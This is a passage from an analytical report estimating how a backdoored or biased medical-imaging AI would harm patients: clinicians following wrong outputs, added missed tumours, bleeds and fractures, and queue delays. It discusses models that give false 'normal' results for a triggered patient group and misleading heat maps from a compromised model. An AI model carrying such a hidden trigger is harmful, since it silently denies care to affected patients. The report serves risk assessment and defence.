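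The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas behind each prediction. These showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. The biased models still lowered this group's accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not statistically significantly different from the drop among clinicians who saw no heat maps.

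This is good evidence that clinicians can follow a model whose errors depend on a patient's age, even when the display shows that something is wrong. It is weaker evidence about missed disease, because The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

Heat maps may work better for specialists. The website Human-AI Coevolution summarises a simulation with six breast radiologists, in which automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the cases where the AI was deliberately wrong, and heat maps roughly halved that rate. Breast radiologists are probably better than general hospital doctors at judging whether a highlighted area makes sense. But the backdoor that Baniecki and Biecek built could also produce a misleading explanation, so a heat map from a compromised model may not be reliable.

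The wording of the advice can also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and the clinicians chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random. They had trained one language model to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

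Clinicians who saw no AI advice treated the groups alike. When the biased model's advice was worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same advice appeared as a flag for risk of violence, the researchers found no significant disparity. For African-American men, though, the estimate was uncertain enough that the disparity could have been as large as with instructions.

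Adam and colleagues showed that group-specific wrong advice can create a disparity in decisions that clinicians otherwise make evenly. Their remedy, which relied on a flag, may not work for scans. Each clinician in their study could read the whole case in a short text and weigh the flag against it. A radiologist has to find the abnormality first, and most imaging software already works by flagging. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers missed more cancers because a flag was absent.

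### When clinicians overrule the software

Some recent studies look more reassuring. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested double reading with mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was an AI for about half of the readings and a radiologist for the rest. The second reader, always a radiologist, saw the first reader's marks before deciding. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had gone first, so second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI than from a radiologist. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

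This scepticism mostly applied to the AI's false alarms. The first readers, human and AI combined, raised 394 false alarms, and the second readers corrected 49% of them. The second readers found only 20 (38%) of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed, and they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did, even though the researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity. So the study gives little reason to expect a second reader to catch a cancer that the AI has missed.

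In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), thirteen US physicians examined 750 ultrasound images with and without AI. They followed 70% of the AI's misses and 76% of its false alarms. The 70% figure probably overstates automation bias, because the physicians missed 46% of abnormal images without AI. If the images the AI missed were of average difficulty, its errors raised the physicians' miss rate on those images by about 24 percentage points. If they were harder than average, the increase was smaller. Overall, AI raised the physicians' sensitivity from 54.2% to 88.5%.

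The best evidence on brain bleeds comes from Khoruzhaya and colleagues. They checked 3,409 head CTs from 67 Moscow hospitals, where radiologists could consult one of three commercial AI products as they worked. The software missed 45 bleeds, and the radiologists reported all 45. This happened in routine care, which makes it more relevant to the example network than any of the tumour experiments.

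The study has weaknesses, though. Using the AI was optional, and the researchers don't say how often radiologists looked at its results. The experts who decided which scans showed a bleed could see both the radiologists' reports and the AI's output. If the radiologist and the AI both missed a bleed, the experts might have missed it too, and the count of 45 out of 45 would then be too favourable.

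In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them, including 52 fractures that the AI had missed. Radiologists can therefore overrule a false "normal", but this count doesn't measure how often they do, because it leaves out every miss that most of them accepted.

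### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Morisset and colleagues counted how often readers repeated the AI's mistakes, including mistakes the readers would have made without it. Sossavi and colleagues' headline result combines false alarms with misses, and there were many more false alarms. Only a comparison of the same cases with and without AI shows how many misses the AI added.

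Whether a wrong output leads to a wrong decision also depends on the finding. Fresh blood usually shows up bright on a head CT, so a radiologist may notice it without help. A small tumour in a breast or lung can blend into the surrounding tissue, so a radiologist may have to search thoroughly to find it.

Trust is another likely cause. The Moscow software raised 293 false alarms on the checked scans, against 4 by the radiologists, which would lead most people to double-check it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, only 3.1% trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. When the tool misses a bleed, this wariness protects the patient only if the radiologist has already noticed it. If the radiologist has missed it too, the two agree, and about half of those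 surveyed said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them.

A backdoored model would work well for most patients, so radiologists would probably trust it as much as any good product. They might check it less than the Moscow radiologists checked theirs.

The laboratory setting could bias the results in either direction. Sánchez points out that 12 of the 40 suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong, a far higher error rate than in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Readers may take less care when no patient is at stake, which would exaggerate the effect. But frequent errors may also make them suspicious, so the effect could be larger in a clinic where the software is almost always right.

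These findings are consistent with the trials in which AI helped. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Radiologists who rely on a model that is usually right will find more cancers, but the same reliance would harm patients in an affected group.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. They still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's output. The AI would then serve as a later check, and a false "normal" would do less damage, but hospitals would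 lose some of the time they hope to save.

### Counting the added misses

The number of findings that clinicians miss because of a backdoor can be estimated as follows:

added misses = triggered cases the model would otherwise have caught × (miss rate with a false "normal" − miss rate unaided)

The subtraction is needed because radiologists would have missed some of these cases anyway. Cases that the model would have wrongly labeled "normal" even without the backdoor don't count either.

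In the example network, 400 scans a year show a bleed in the affected group. Suppose the trigger is present in 30% of them, or 120 scans, which makes this backdoor milder than the earlier one that hid half. At its normal sensitivity of 95%, the model would have caught 114 of these bleeds, so the backdoor causes 114 extra model misses.

The widest gap between miss rates in Bernstein and colleagues' study is 30.3 percentage points (33.0% versus 2.7%). If that gap applied to the 114 bleeds that the backdoor hides from the model each year, radiologists would miss about 35 more of them than they otherwise would. They would still find most of the 114.

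This estimate borrows a figure for lung cancer on chest X-rays and applies it to bleeding on head CTs. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption about the human reading | Gap (percentage points) | Added misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists find every bleed, as in Moscow | 0 | 0 |
| Bernstein and colleagues' narrowest gap | 18.0 | 21 |
| Bernstein and colleagues' widest gap | 30.3 | 35 |
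| Taib and colleagues' gap for breast cancer | 32 | 36 |
| Nobody reads scans that the model calls normal | 97.3 | 111 |

The last row assumes that radiologists would otherwise have missed 2.7% of the bleeds. If the software only sorted the queue and radiologists read as carefully as ever, they would miss no additional bleeds, but 114 patients would wait longer for a diagnosis.

The true number of missed bleeds is probably well below 35. The Moscow radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the software had missed, and those were probably harder to see than average. But 45 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of around 6%, which would mean about seven missed bleeds in the example network. A gap of 20 to 30 points is more plausible for small tumours, because the experiments that produced that figure tested cancers.

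## Harm from missed tumours

When a radiologist reports a scan as normal, usually nobody books a follow-up scan or a biopsy. A missed tumour then keeps growing until it causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan. By then it may have reached a later stage, meaning it is larger or has spread further. The patient may need harsher treatment and have a smaller chance of survival.

It is hard to establish how often a missed tumour leads to a worse outcome. The best evidence on lung cancer comes from patients who went to their doctor with symptoms, and the best evidence on breast cancer comes from screening.

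### Lung cancers that the first X-ray missed

*Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* (Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues, 2021) examined missed lung cancers in ordinary care, without AI. The study covered 2,129 people in Leeds whose family doctor had ordered a chest X-ray in the year before their lung cancer diagnosis. For 376 of them (17.7%), the report on the first X-ray either called it normal or mentioned an abnormality without advising further tests.

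The 376 patients whose X-ray was negative waited a median of 204 days from X-ray to diagnosis, against 43 days for patients whose X-ray had raised suspicion. Only 98 of the 376 had another X-ray through their family doctor before diagnosis, and 30 of those repeat X-rays were also negative. A repeat X-ray might help even less if a backdoor responded to the patient's age or sex, because the same trigger would be present at every scan.

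Patients whose X-ray missed the cancer did not have more advanced disease overall than those whose X-ray was positive. Lung cancer is staged from I, when it is small and confined to the lung, to IV, when it has spread to other organs. At diagnosis, 66.5% of patients with a negative X-ray were at stage III or IV, compared with 70.7% of those with a positive one. Patients with a negative X-ray also lived longer after it, with a median of 412 days compared with 328.

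The delay may still have caused harm. Advanced tumours tend to be easier to see, so the patients with positive X-rays were probably sicker to begin with. The study also made missed cancers look less dangerous by leaving out patients whose missed cancer took more than a year to diagnose or who died before diagnosis.

Bradley and colleagues also compared only the patients who waited at least six weeks for a diagnosis. Among these, 64.3% of those with a negative X-ray had late-stage cancer, against 54.8% of those with a positive one. But this analysis has the opposite problem, because it drops 854 patients with positive X-rays, most of whom had late-stage disease, and only 26 with negative ones. The true effect on stage may well lie between the two results.

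Some of the 376 cancers may have been too small to see on the first X-ray. A backdoor matters only for visible cancers, and reviews of old images show that doctors do overlook those. In *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, Tokgöz Akyıl, Abalı and colleagues (2025) re-examined earlier images of newly diagnosed lung cancer patients in Istanbul. Of 100 patients, 76 had earlier images, and 30 had an abnormality nobody had recognised. There is little evidence on how much such misses harm patients. Bradley and colleagues cite a review of 28 patients that found no link between a missed cancer and survival, but a study that small could easily fail to detect a real effect.

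Experienced radiologists can miss even large tumours. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* describes a radiologist with 16 years' experience who called a chest X-ray normal when the patient had a 6.8 cm tumour. The radiologist changed the answer after an AI marked the spot. A model with a backdoor triggered by that patient might have left the image unmarked.

### What weeks of delay cost

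Researchers have studied a different delay, the wait between diagnosis and treatment, in far more patients. Hanna and colleagues combined 34 studies with 1,272,681 patients in the BMJ in 2020. The risk of death rose by 6–8% for each four-week delay in surgery, according to *Effekt von Behandlungsverzögerungen auf die Mortalität von Krebserkrankungen*, a German summary of the analysis. *Prolonged time to breast cancer surgery and the risk of metastasis* reports the figure for breast cancer as 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%).

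Newer work points to a somewhat larger effect. *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found that a 12-week delay raised the risk of death from any cause by 39% and the risk of death from breast cancer by 71%. An 8% increase for every four weeks of delay would compound to 26% over 12 weeks. The confidence intervals overlap, though, and results varied between the studies behind the 39% figure much more than chance would explain.

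Estimates vary even more across cancers. *Delayed care for patients with newly diagnosed cancer due to COVID-19*, a French analysis, found published estimates ranging from 0.5% per week of delay to 169% per 12 weeks. Slow-growing lymphomas and low-risk prostate cancers were exceptions to the general pattern of harm.

All 34 studies that Hanna and colleagues combined used existing records, so the delay may not have caused all the extra deaths. A patient with heart disease, for example, may wait longer for surgery and also be more likely to die of something else. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* provides a hint of this. It linked a 12-week delay to a 47% higher risk of death from any cause but only a 23% higher risk of death from the cancer, and the second increase was not statistically significant. Doctors may also treat the most dangerous cases sooner,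 which would make delay look safer than it is.

These figures should not be extended to missed tumours, because they describe patients waiting for surgery, who already have a diagnosis. A patient with a missed tumour may have a cancer that is still tiny, or one that will not grow much before the next scan. If the risk of death rose by 8% every four weeks for two years, it would also end up more than seven times as high, and nobody has measured an increase like that.

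### Lead time and tumours that would not have mattered

Survival by stage seems to offer a more direct estimate. Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, a physician's newsletter, puts five-year survival above 99% for breast cancer found before it spreads. Late-stage cancers have much lower survival, but a missed tumour may not account for the whole gap.

Lead time makes that gap misleading. It is the interval between when a scan finds a cancer and when symptoms would have revealed it. Suppose a woman's tumour would cause a lump in 2029 and kill her in 2033. If a mammogram finds it in 2026 but treatment makes no difference, she still dies in 2033. She survives seven years after diagnosis instead of four, so she counts as a five-year survivor only because she was diagnosed earlier.

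Missing a tumour may not change the outcome if the tumour had already spread by the time of the scan, or if it grows so slowly that the next screening round finds it while it is still curable. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime, so missing one spares the patient unnecessary treatment. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. The deaths caused by missing a tumour come from cancers that were curable at the time of the scan but incurable by the time doctors found them.

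A missed tumour can harm a patient even if it doesn't shorten their life. The Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport's *Preventief gezondheidsbeleid* (2026), a letter to parliament, notes that early detection often allows less invasive treatment. Costs give a rough idea of the difference in treatment. According to Blackstone, care for an insured American woman in the two years after a breast cancer diagnosis costs about $97,000 at stage I or II and $183,000 at stage IV.

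### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial, cited in the previous section for its higher cancer detection, also followed women for two years to see which cancers screening had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

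An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round. The table combines the paper's results with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
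| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The results therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20% with AI-supported screening, which was the trial's aim.

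Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) appeared over the next two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have caused no symptoms in that time, and some might never have caused any. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer interval cancers. This fits an estimate cited by ecancer that 20–30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram, which would be 19 to 28 of the 93 in the group without AI.

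Harm from a missed breast cancer is often slow to appear and sometimes never does. But cancers that surface early tend to be more dangerous. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 38 large interval cancers, compared with 59 and 48 in the other group. The researchers present these differences as descriptive and do not claim statistical significance.

A backdoor could take this benefit away from one group of women. If it only cancelled the gain in detection for 8% of women, a programme screening 100,000 women would find about 11 fewer cancers in that group. The loss could be larger, because a woman with a hidden cancer and a low risk score would also have her scan read by one radiologist instead of two.

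The trial can't show how much larger, because its AI had no known backdoor. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is reassuring, but the researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, so a gap between racial groups could have gone undetected.

### Where AI has taken a reader's place

At least two screening services already use AI in place of one of the two readers in routine care. In the Capital Region of Denmark, AI has been the first reader for low-risk mammograms since November 2021, with a radiologist as the second. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that 53,438 of 79,270 screenings (67%) were read this way up to the end of 2022.

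The remaining radiologist catches some of the AI's mistakes. Radiologists found 14 cancers among the mammograms that the AI had scored as low-risk. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which only the radiologist could consult. An earlier mammogram could also help a radiologist catch a cancer that a backdoored AI missed, but a woman at her first screening would not have one.

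But 14 cancers in 53,438 screenings is about one in 3,800, so a radiologist reading these mammograms has little reason to expect cancer. The radiologists recalled only 0.40% of these women for more tests, compared with 6.65% of those with higher scores. A backdoor would move the affected group's cancers from the set of mammograms that radiologists examine most closely to the set in which they almost never find cancer.

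The programme's early results are good. Its cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82% after it introduced AI, and the share of invasive tumours no larger than one centimetre rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. Data on interval cancers, which would show more directly what the new system misses, were not yet available when Vejborg presented in February 2026.

Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm went further in June 2023, when it replaced one of the two radiologists who read its screening mammograms with AI. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital invites 80,000 women a year and that 75–80% attend. The change followed a study of 55,581 women in which AI and one radiologist found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and AI alone found 246.

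The hospital is now interested in using AI alone. This would go further than Vara's certified software, which clears only some mammograms without a radiologist.

Other countries are still running trials. Recruitment for the UK's EDITH trial began in November 2026, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women and test whether AI can replace one of the two human readers. British women attend screening every three years and Swedish women every two, so a cancer that the AI hides could grow for a year longer in Britain before the next mammogram.

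Two radiologists still read each mammogram as standard in Norway, but a trial there is testing AI with 150,000 participants. In the trial, one radiologist reads mammograms with a risk score of 1 to 7, and two read those scored 8 to 10, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a separate study of past Norwegian scans, suggests that a more drastic change, sending only the high-risk scans for a radiologist's second read, could cut human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

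### From missed cancers to deaths

A rough calculation for lung cancer shows how these steps combine. Suppose a hospital network takes chest X-rays of 1,000 people with lung cancer each year. At the rate in Leeds, that would correspond to a population of about 2.8 million. The affected group again makes up 8% of patients, and a backdoor hides half of the cancers that the model would normally flag in that group.

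| Step | Assumption | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers in the affected group | 8% of 1,000 | 80 |
| Cancers the model would normally flag | Sensitivity of 80% (invented) | 64 |
| Cancers the backdoor hides from the model | Half | 32 |
| Cancers that radiologists miss as a result | Miss rate rises by 30.3 percentage points (Bernstein and colleagues) | 9.7 |
| Extra late-stage diagnoses | Late-stage share rises by 9.5 points (Bradley and colleagues) | 0.9 |
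| Extra deaths within five years | Survival of 60% at early stages and 15% at late stages (invented) | 0.4 |

Under these assumptions, the backdoor causes about ten missed cancers a year and one additional death every two or three years. The result is sensitive to the assumptions about whether a radiologist still reads the X-rays and how much the delay changes the cancer's stage.

| Who reads X-rays the model calls normal | Effect of the delay on stage | Missed cancers a year | Extra late-stage diagnoses | Extra deaths |
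|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | None, as in the overall Leeds comparison | 9.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologists | 9.5 points more at a late stage | 9.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Radiologists | Every early cancer becomes late | 9.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Nobody | 9.5 points more at a late stage | 31 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Nobody | Every early cancer becomes late | 31 | 14 | 6.3 |

In the rows where every early cancer becomes late, the assumed starting share of early cancers is 45.2%, the share among the Leeds patients who had a positive X-ray and waited at least six weeks for a diagnosis. In the rows without a human reader, the assumed share of cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway is 2.7%, as before.

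Lead time exaggerates the survival gap between early and late cancers, which probably inflates the death figures. But the calculation also leaves out deaths from tumours that grow and become harder to cure without moving from the early stages to the late ones, so the figures are probably too low in that respect.

In the preprint version of Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer example, a poisoned model causes hundreds of late diagnoses over three years. The network here would miss about 29 cancers in that time if radiologists kept reading the X-rays and about 93 if they didn't. To cause hundreds of late diagnoses, the attack would need a much larger network or affected group, or a backdoor that made a model working without human readers miss nearly every cancer in the group.

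## Harm from missed haemorrhages and fractures

A bleed in the head can kill within hours, and an unstable broken neck can injure the spinal cord the next time the patient moves, whereas a missed tumour usually takes months or years to cause harm. However, patients with bleeds or fractures are often still in hospital when the software gives its wrong answer, so somebody has a better chance of correcting it in time.

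### Minutes lost in the reading queue

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled how waiting times change when software moves flagged scans to the front of the queue. The FDA team assumed that scans arrive at random and that a radiologist sets aside an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives.

In the simplest case there is one radiologist, and every scan takes the same average time, T, to read. If ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that reading fills, and ρ₊ is the share that flagged scans fill, the average waits are:

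- without software: T × ρ / (1 − ρ)
- flagged scans: T × ρ₊ / (1 − ρ₊)
- unflagged scans: T × [1 / ((1 − ρ)(1 − ρ₊)) − 1]

In Thompson and colleagues' example, a scan takes 10 minutes to read, 10% of scans show the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. It therefore flags about 19% of scans, roughly half of them wrongly. The formulas give these waits in minutes:

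| Share of the radiologist's time filled | Without software | Flagged scan | Unflagged scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 80% | 40 | 2 | 49 |
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 111 |

At 80%, a patient whose bleed the software misses waits 47 minutes longer than if it had worked, and 9 minutes longer than if the hospital had no software at all. (The paper's text puts the average saving at this load at about an hour, which can't be right if the average wait without software is 40 minutes.)

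A backdoor's victims would be in much the same position as patients whose condition the software was never built to find. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated such patients in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. In one scenario, the hospital had AI software to detect blocked brain arteries and subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer lining), but not subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain). Patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited considerably longer than they would have without AI, because patients with the other two conditions kept overtaking them. Mastrianni and colleagues have not yet checked this multi-product model against real hospital data.

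Measured time savings from this kind of software are often smaller than the formulas suggest. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 38 studies in which AI shortened the time to a report by an average of 4.3 minutes for brain bleeds. Across all conditions, software that reordered the queue cut the time by 43.7%, and software that only displayed an alert cut it by 7.6%. Kim, Jang and Oh found that radiologists did read bleeds sooner after their hospital introduced AI. But Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* summarises a US study in which reports on bleeds took 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, so a false "normal" at a hospital like that would hardly delay the patient's report.

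### Which bleeds the software misses

AI products that detect bleeds on head CTs vary widely in accuracy. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products, all cleared in both Europe and the United States, on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The best, made by Aidoc, found 90.3% of the bleeds. The other two, whose makers asked for anonymity, found 61.4% and 63.6%. By comparison, Mastrianni and colleagues calculated an average sensitivity of 93.6% from the FDA summaries of 12 cleared products.

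*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7% across 32 studies. Only 13 of the 19 products it identified had any published study.

Three smaller studies give more detail on the bleeds that software misses. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examines a product that a UK company uses to read scans remotely for 44 hospitals. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Aidoc's software in Salzburg on patients who had just had a clot removed from a brain artery. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir, 2026) covers emergency patients in Turkey.

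| Study | Scans | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Järlevi and colleagues, product A | 3,902 | 176 | 61.4% | 97.2% |
| Same study, product B | 3,902 | 176 | 63.6% | 97.5% |
| Same study, Aidoc | 3,902 | 176 | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| Pettet and colleagues | 1,315 | 112 | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Khoruzhaya and colleagues, three products | 3,409 | 1,101 | 95.9% | 87.4% |
| Endler and colleagues | 495 | 197 | 95.9% | 84.6% |
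| Damar and colleagues | 375 | 235 | 94.0% | 87.9% |

In the UK audit, the software missed 16 bleeds, none of which the auditors judged significant. Nine were subarachnoid, and the auditors described eight of those as small or tiny. Some of the paper's authors work for the software's maker, and only one auditor checked each scan. In the Moscow study, subarachnoid bleeds made up about three quarters of the software's misses.

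The 14 Turkish misses are more worrying. Most were small or thin, but two were epidural haematomas, which form between the skull and the brain's outer lining and can need emergency surgery.

Ordinary misses are a poor guide to what a backdoor would hide. As with tumours, a backdoor could hide large bleeds as well as faint findings, though a radiologist would be much less likely to overlook a large bleed.

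The UK audit found no link between the software's errors and patients' age or sex. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the sexes ran from 0.36 to 7.03, so the audit could have overlooked a severalfold difference. It also counted misses and false alarms together.

### Who catches the missed bleeds

The radiologists in the Stockholm study worked without AI. An on-call doctor, usually a trainee, read each scan first, and a qualified radiologist read it again within a few days. Aidoc's software missed 17 bleeds. The combined results that Järlevi and colleagues report imply that the first reader found 10 of these and the second reader 15.

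The Moscow radiologists, by contrast, caught every bleed that the software had missed. The Stockholm trainees had less experience, which probably explains part of the difference. Even the Stockholm figures may be too favourable, because Järlevi and colleagues did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both readers and all three products had classified as normal.

The bleeds that Aidoc's software found are a better guide to the harm from a backdoor, because a backdoor would hide bleeds that the software would otherwise find. The first reader missed 17 of these 159 bleeds (10.7%), and the second reader missed 6 (3.8%). A flag from a working model can prompt the first reader to look again at such cases. If the first reader's miss rate applied to the 114 bleeds that a backdoor hides each year in the example network, the first reader would miss about 12 of them, and automation bias could raise that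 number.

The estimate of 12 assumes that radiologists act on every correct flag, but the Moscow radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the software had flagged. The loss would probably be largest where junior doctors read scans alone. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of 682 patients with head injuries, found that AI and junior radiologists did better together than either did separately.

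### Rebleeding and late surgery

The harm from a missed bleed depends on its type. Many of the small subarachnoid bleeds on emergency scans come from a blow to the head, and many of those need only observation. The most dangerous subarachnoid bleeds come from an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) that has burst and may burst again. Doctors can close off the aneurysm only if they know it is there. The American Heart Association's 2012 guideline put the risk of rebleeding at 4% to 14% in the first 24 hours, with the highest risk 2 to 12 hours after the first bleed.

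Kowalski and colleagues studied 482 patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage (JAMA, 2004). Doctors had initially misdiagnosed 56 of them (12%), most often with migraine or tension headache. Twelve of the 56 bled again before doctors made the right diagnosis. Among patients who were fully alert when they first sought help, those who had been misdiagnosed were more likely to be dead or severely disabled a year later. In a newer cohort, Ois and colleagues (Stroke, 2019) also linked misdiagnosis to a worse prognosis in patients who had arrived in good condition.

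Only part of this harm resembles what a backdoor would cause. In 73% of the misdiagnosed patients, the error Kowalski and colleagues identified was the doctor's failure to order a CT, which a model that reads CTs cannot affect. The study may also understate the danger, because it included only patients who eventually reached a specialist hospital and so missed anyone who died at home with the wrong diagnosis.

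The main danger with other bleeds is that they grow. According to Khoruzhaya and colleagues, most of the expansion happens in the first 6 to 24 hours. A 47-minute delay in the queue takes up part of that time, and if the radiologist then misses the bleed, the whole period can pass without treatment. Surgeons can drain a subdural or epidural haematoma that presses on the brain, but the longer the pressure lasts, the more brain tissue it can destroy.

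Patients with a missed brain haemorrhage often become drowsy or confused as the bleed grows, which usually leads staff to order another scan. This helps patients who are still in hospital more than those who have been sent home.

### Drugs that a missed bleed makes dangerous

A blocked artery or a bleed can cause a stroke, and the symptoms can be the same. Clot-dissolving drugs can save brain tissue if the cause is a blockage, but they can make a bleed fatal. Doctors therefore use a head CT to rule out bleeding before giving these drugs.

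Software that misses a bleed can do serious harm if a clinician relies on its "normal" result when deciding to treat. In the UK audit, 98.6% of the scans that the software called clear had no bleed, and Pettet and colleagues suggest that such reliability could help decide who can have clot-dissolving treatment. This figure would not hold for a group affected by a backdoor. The example network scans 4,000 patients a year in that group, and 400 of them have a bleed. If the software has a specificity of 94%, about 0.6% of the scans it calls normal would contain a bleed without a backdoor. A backdoor that hides half of the group's bleeds would raise that to 5.6%, or about one scan in 18.

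Stroke teams usually look at the CT themselves before they treat, and they should spot a large bleed. The risk is greater with a small bleed, or at a hospital with nobody experienced on duty.

Anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs, which make blood less likely to clot, pose a similar problem over a longer period. Nearly all patients who have had a stroke from a blocked artery need one of these drugs to prevent another stroke. Guidelines recommend a follow-up scan before starting the drug, because tissue damaged by the stroke can bleed after doctors reopen the artery.

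Endler and colleagues tested software on those follow-up scans. It missed 8 of 197 bleeds, while the routine radiology reports missed 16. Five of the software's misses were scattered pinpoint bleeds, which don't necessarily rule out early anticoagulants. The other three were subarachnoid bleeds, and there is little evidence on whether early treatment is safe for those patients. The software found every case in which the damaged tissue had bled more heavily, so a backdoor that hid such cases would be much more serious than its usual errors.

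The researchers suggest that software might one day clear patients for these drugs when no radiologist is available, though they say the evidence does not yet support this. Using software this way would remove the person most likely to notice a false "normal". The researchers did not follow patients who received a drug after a missed bleed, so the study cannot show how often such a mistake causes serious harm.

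### Why emergency departments miss fractures

Fractures are among the most common diagnoses that emergency departments miss. In a British department that Guly described in the Emergency Medicine Journal in 2001, missed fractures made up about 80% of the 953 diagnostic errors recorded over four years. The most common cause was a misread X-ray.

Fractures can be hard to see on an X-ray. A crack can be thinner than the normal lines in a bone, and it may show from only one angle. Children's bones also have growth plates, strips of cartilage that look like gaps on an X-ray. In many hospitals, an emergency doctor or nurse acts on the X-ray before a radiologist has reported it, so a false "no fracture" from the AI may reach the less specialised reader first.

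Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 94 radiography students and radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them but are not radiologists. Each participant looked at three examinations of the arm or hand. AI feedback generally made participants more accurate, except when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, so people may respond differently to a more accurate product.

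### Hip, neck and childhood fractures

A person with a cracked hip can sometimes still walk. If an X-ray appears normal and the hospital sends the patient home, the broken ends may shift. Surgeons can often fix the crack with screws before this happens, but afterwards the patient may need a partial or total hip replacement.

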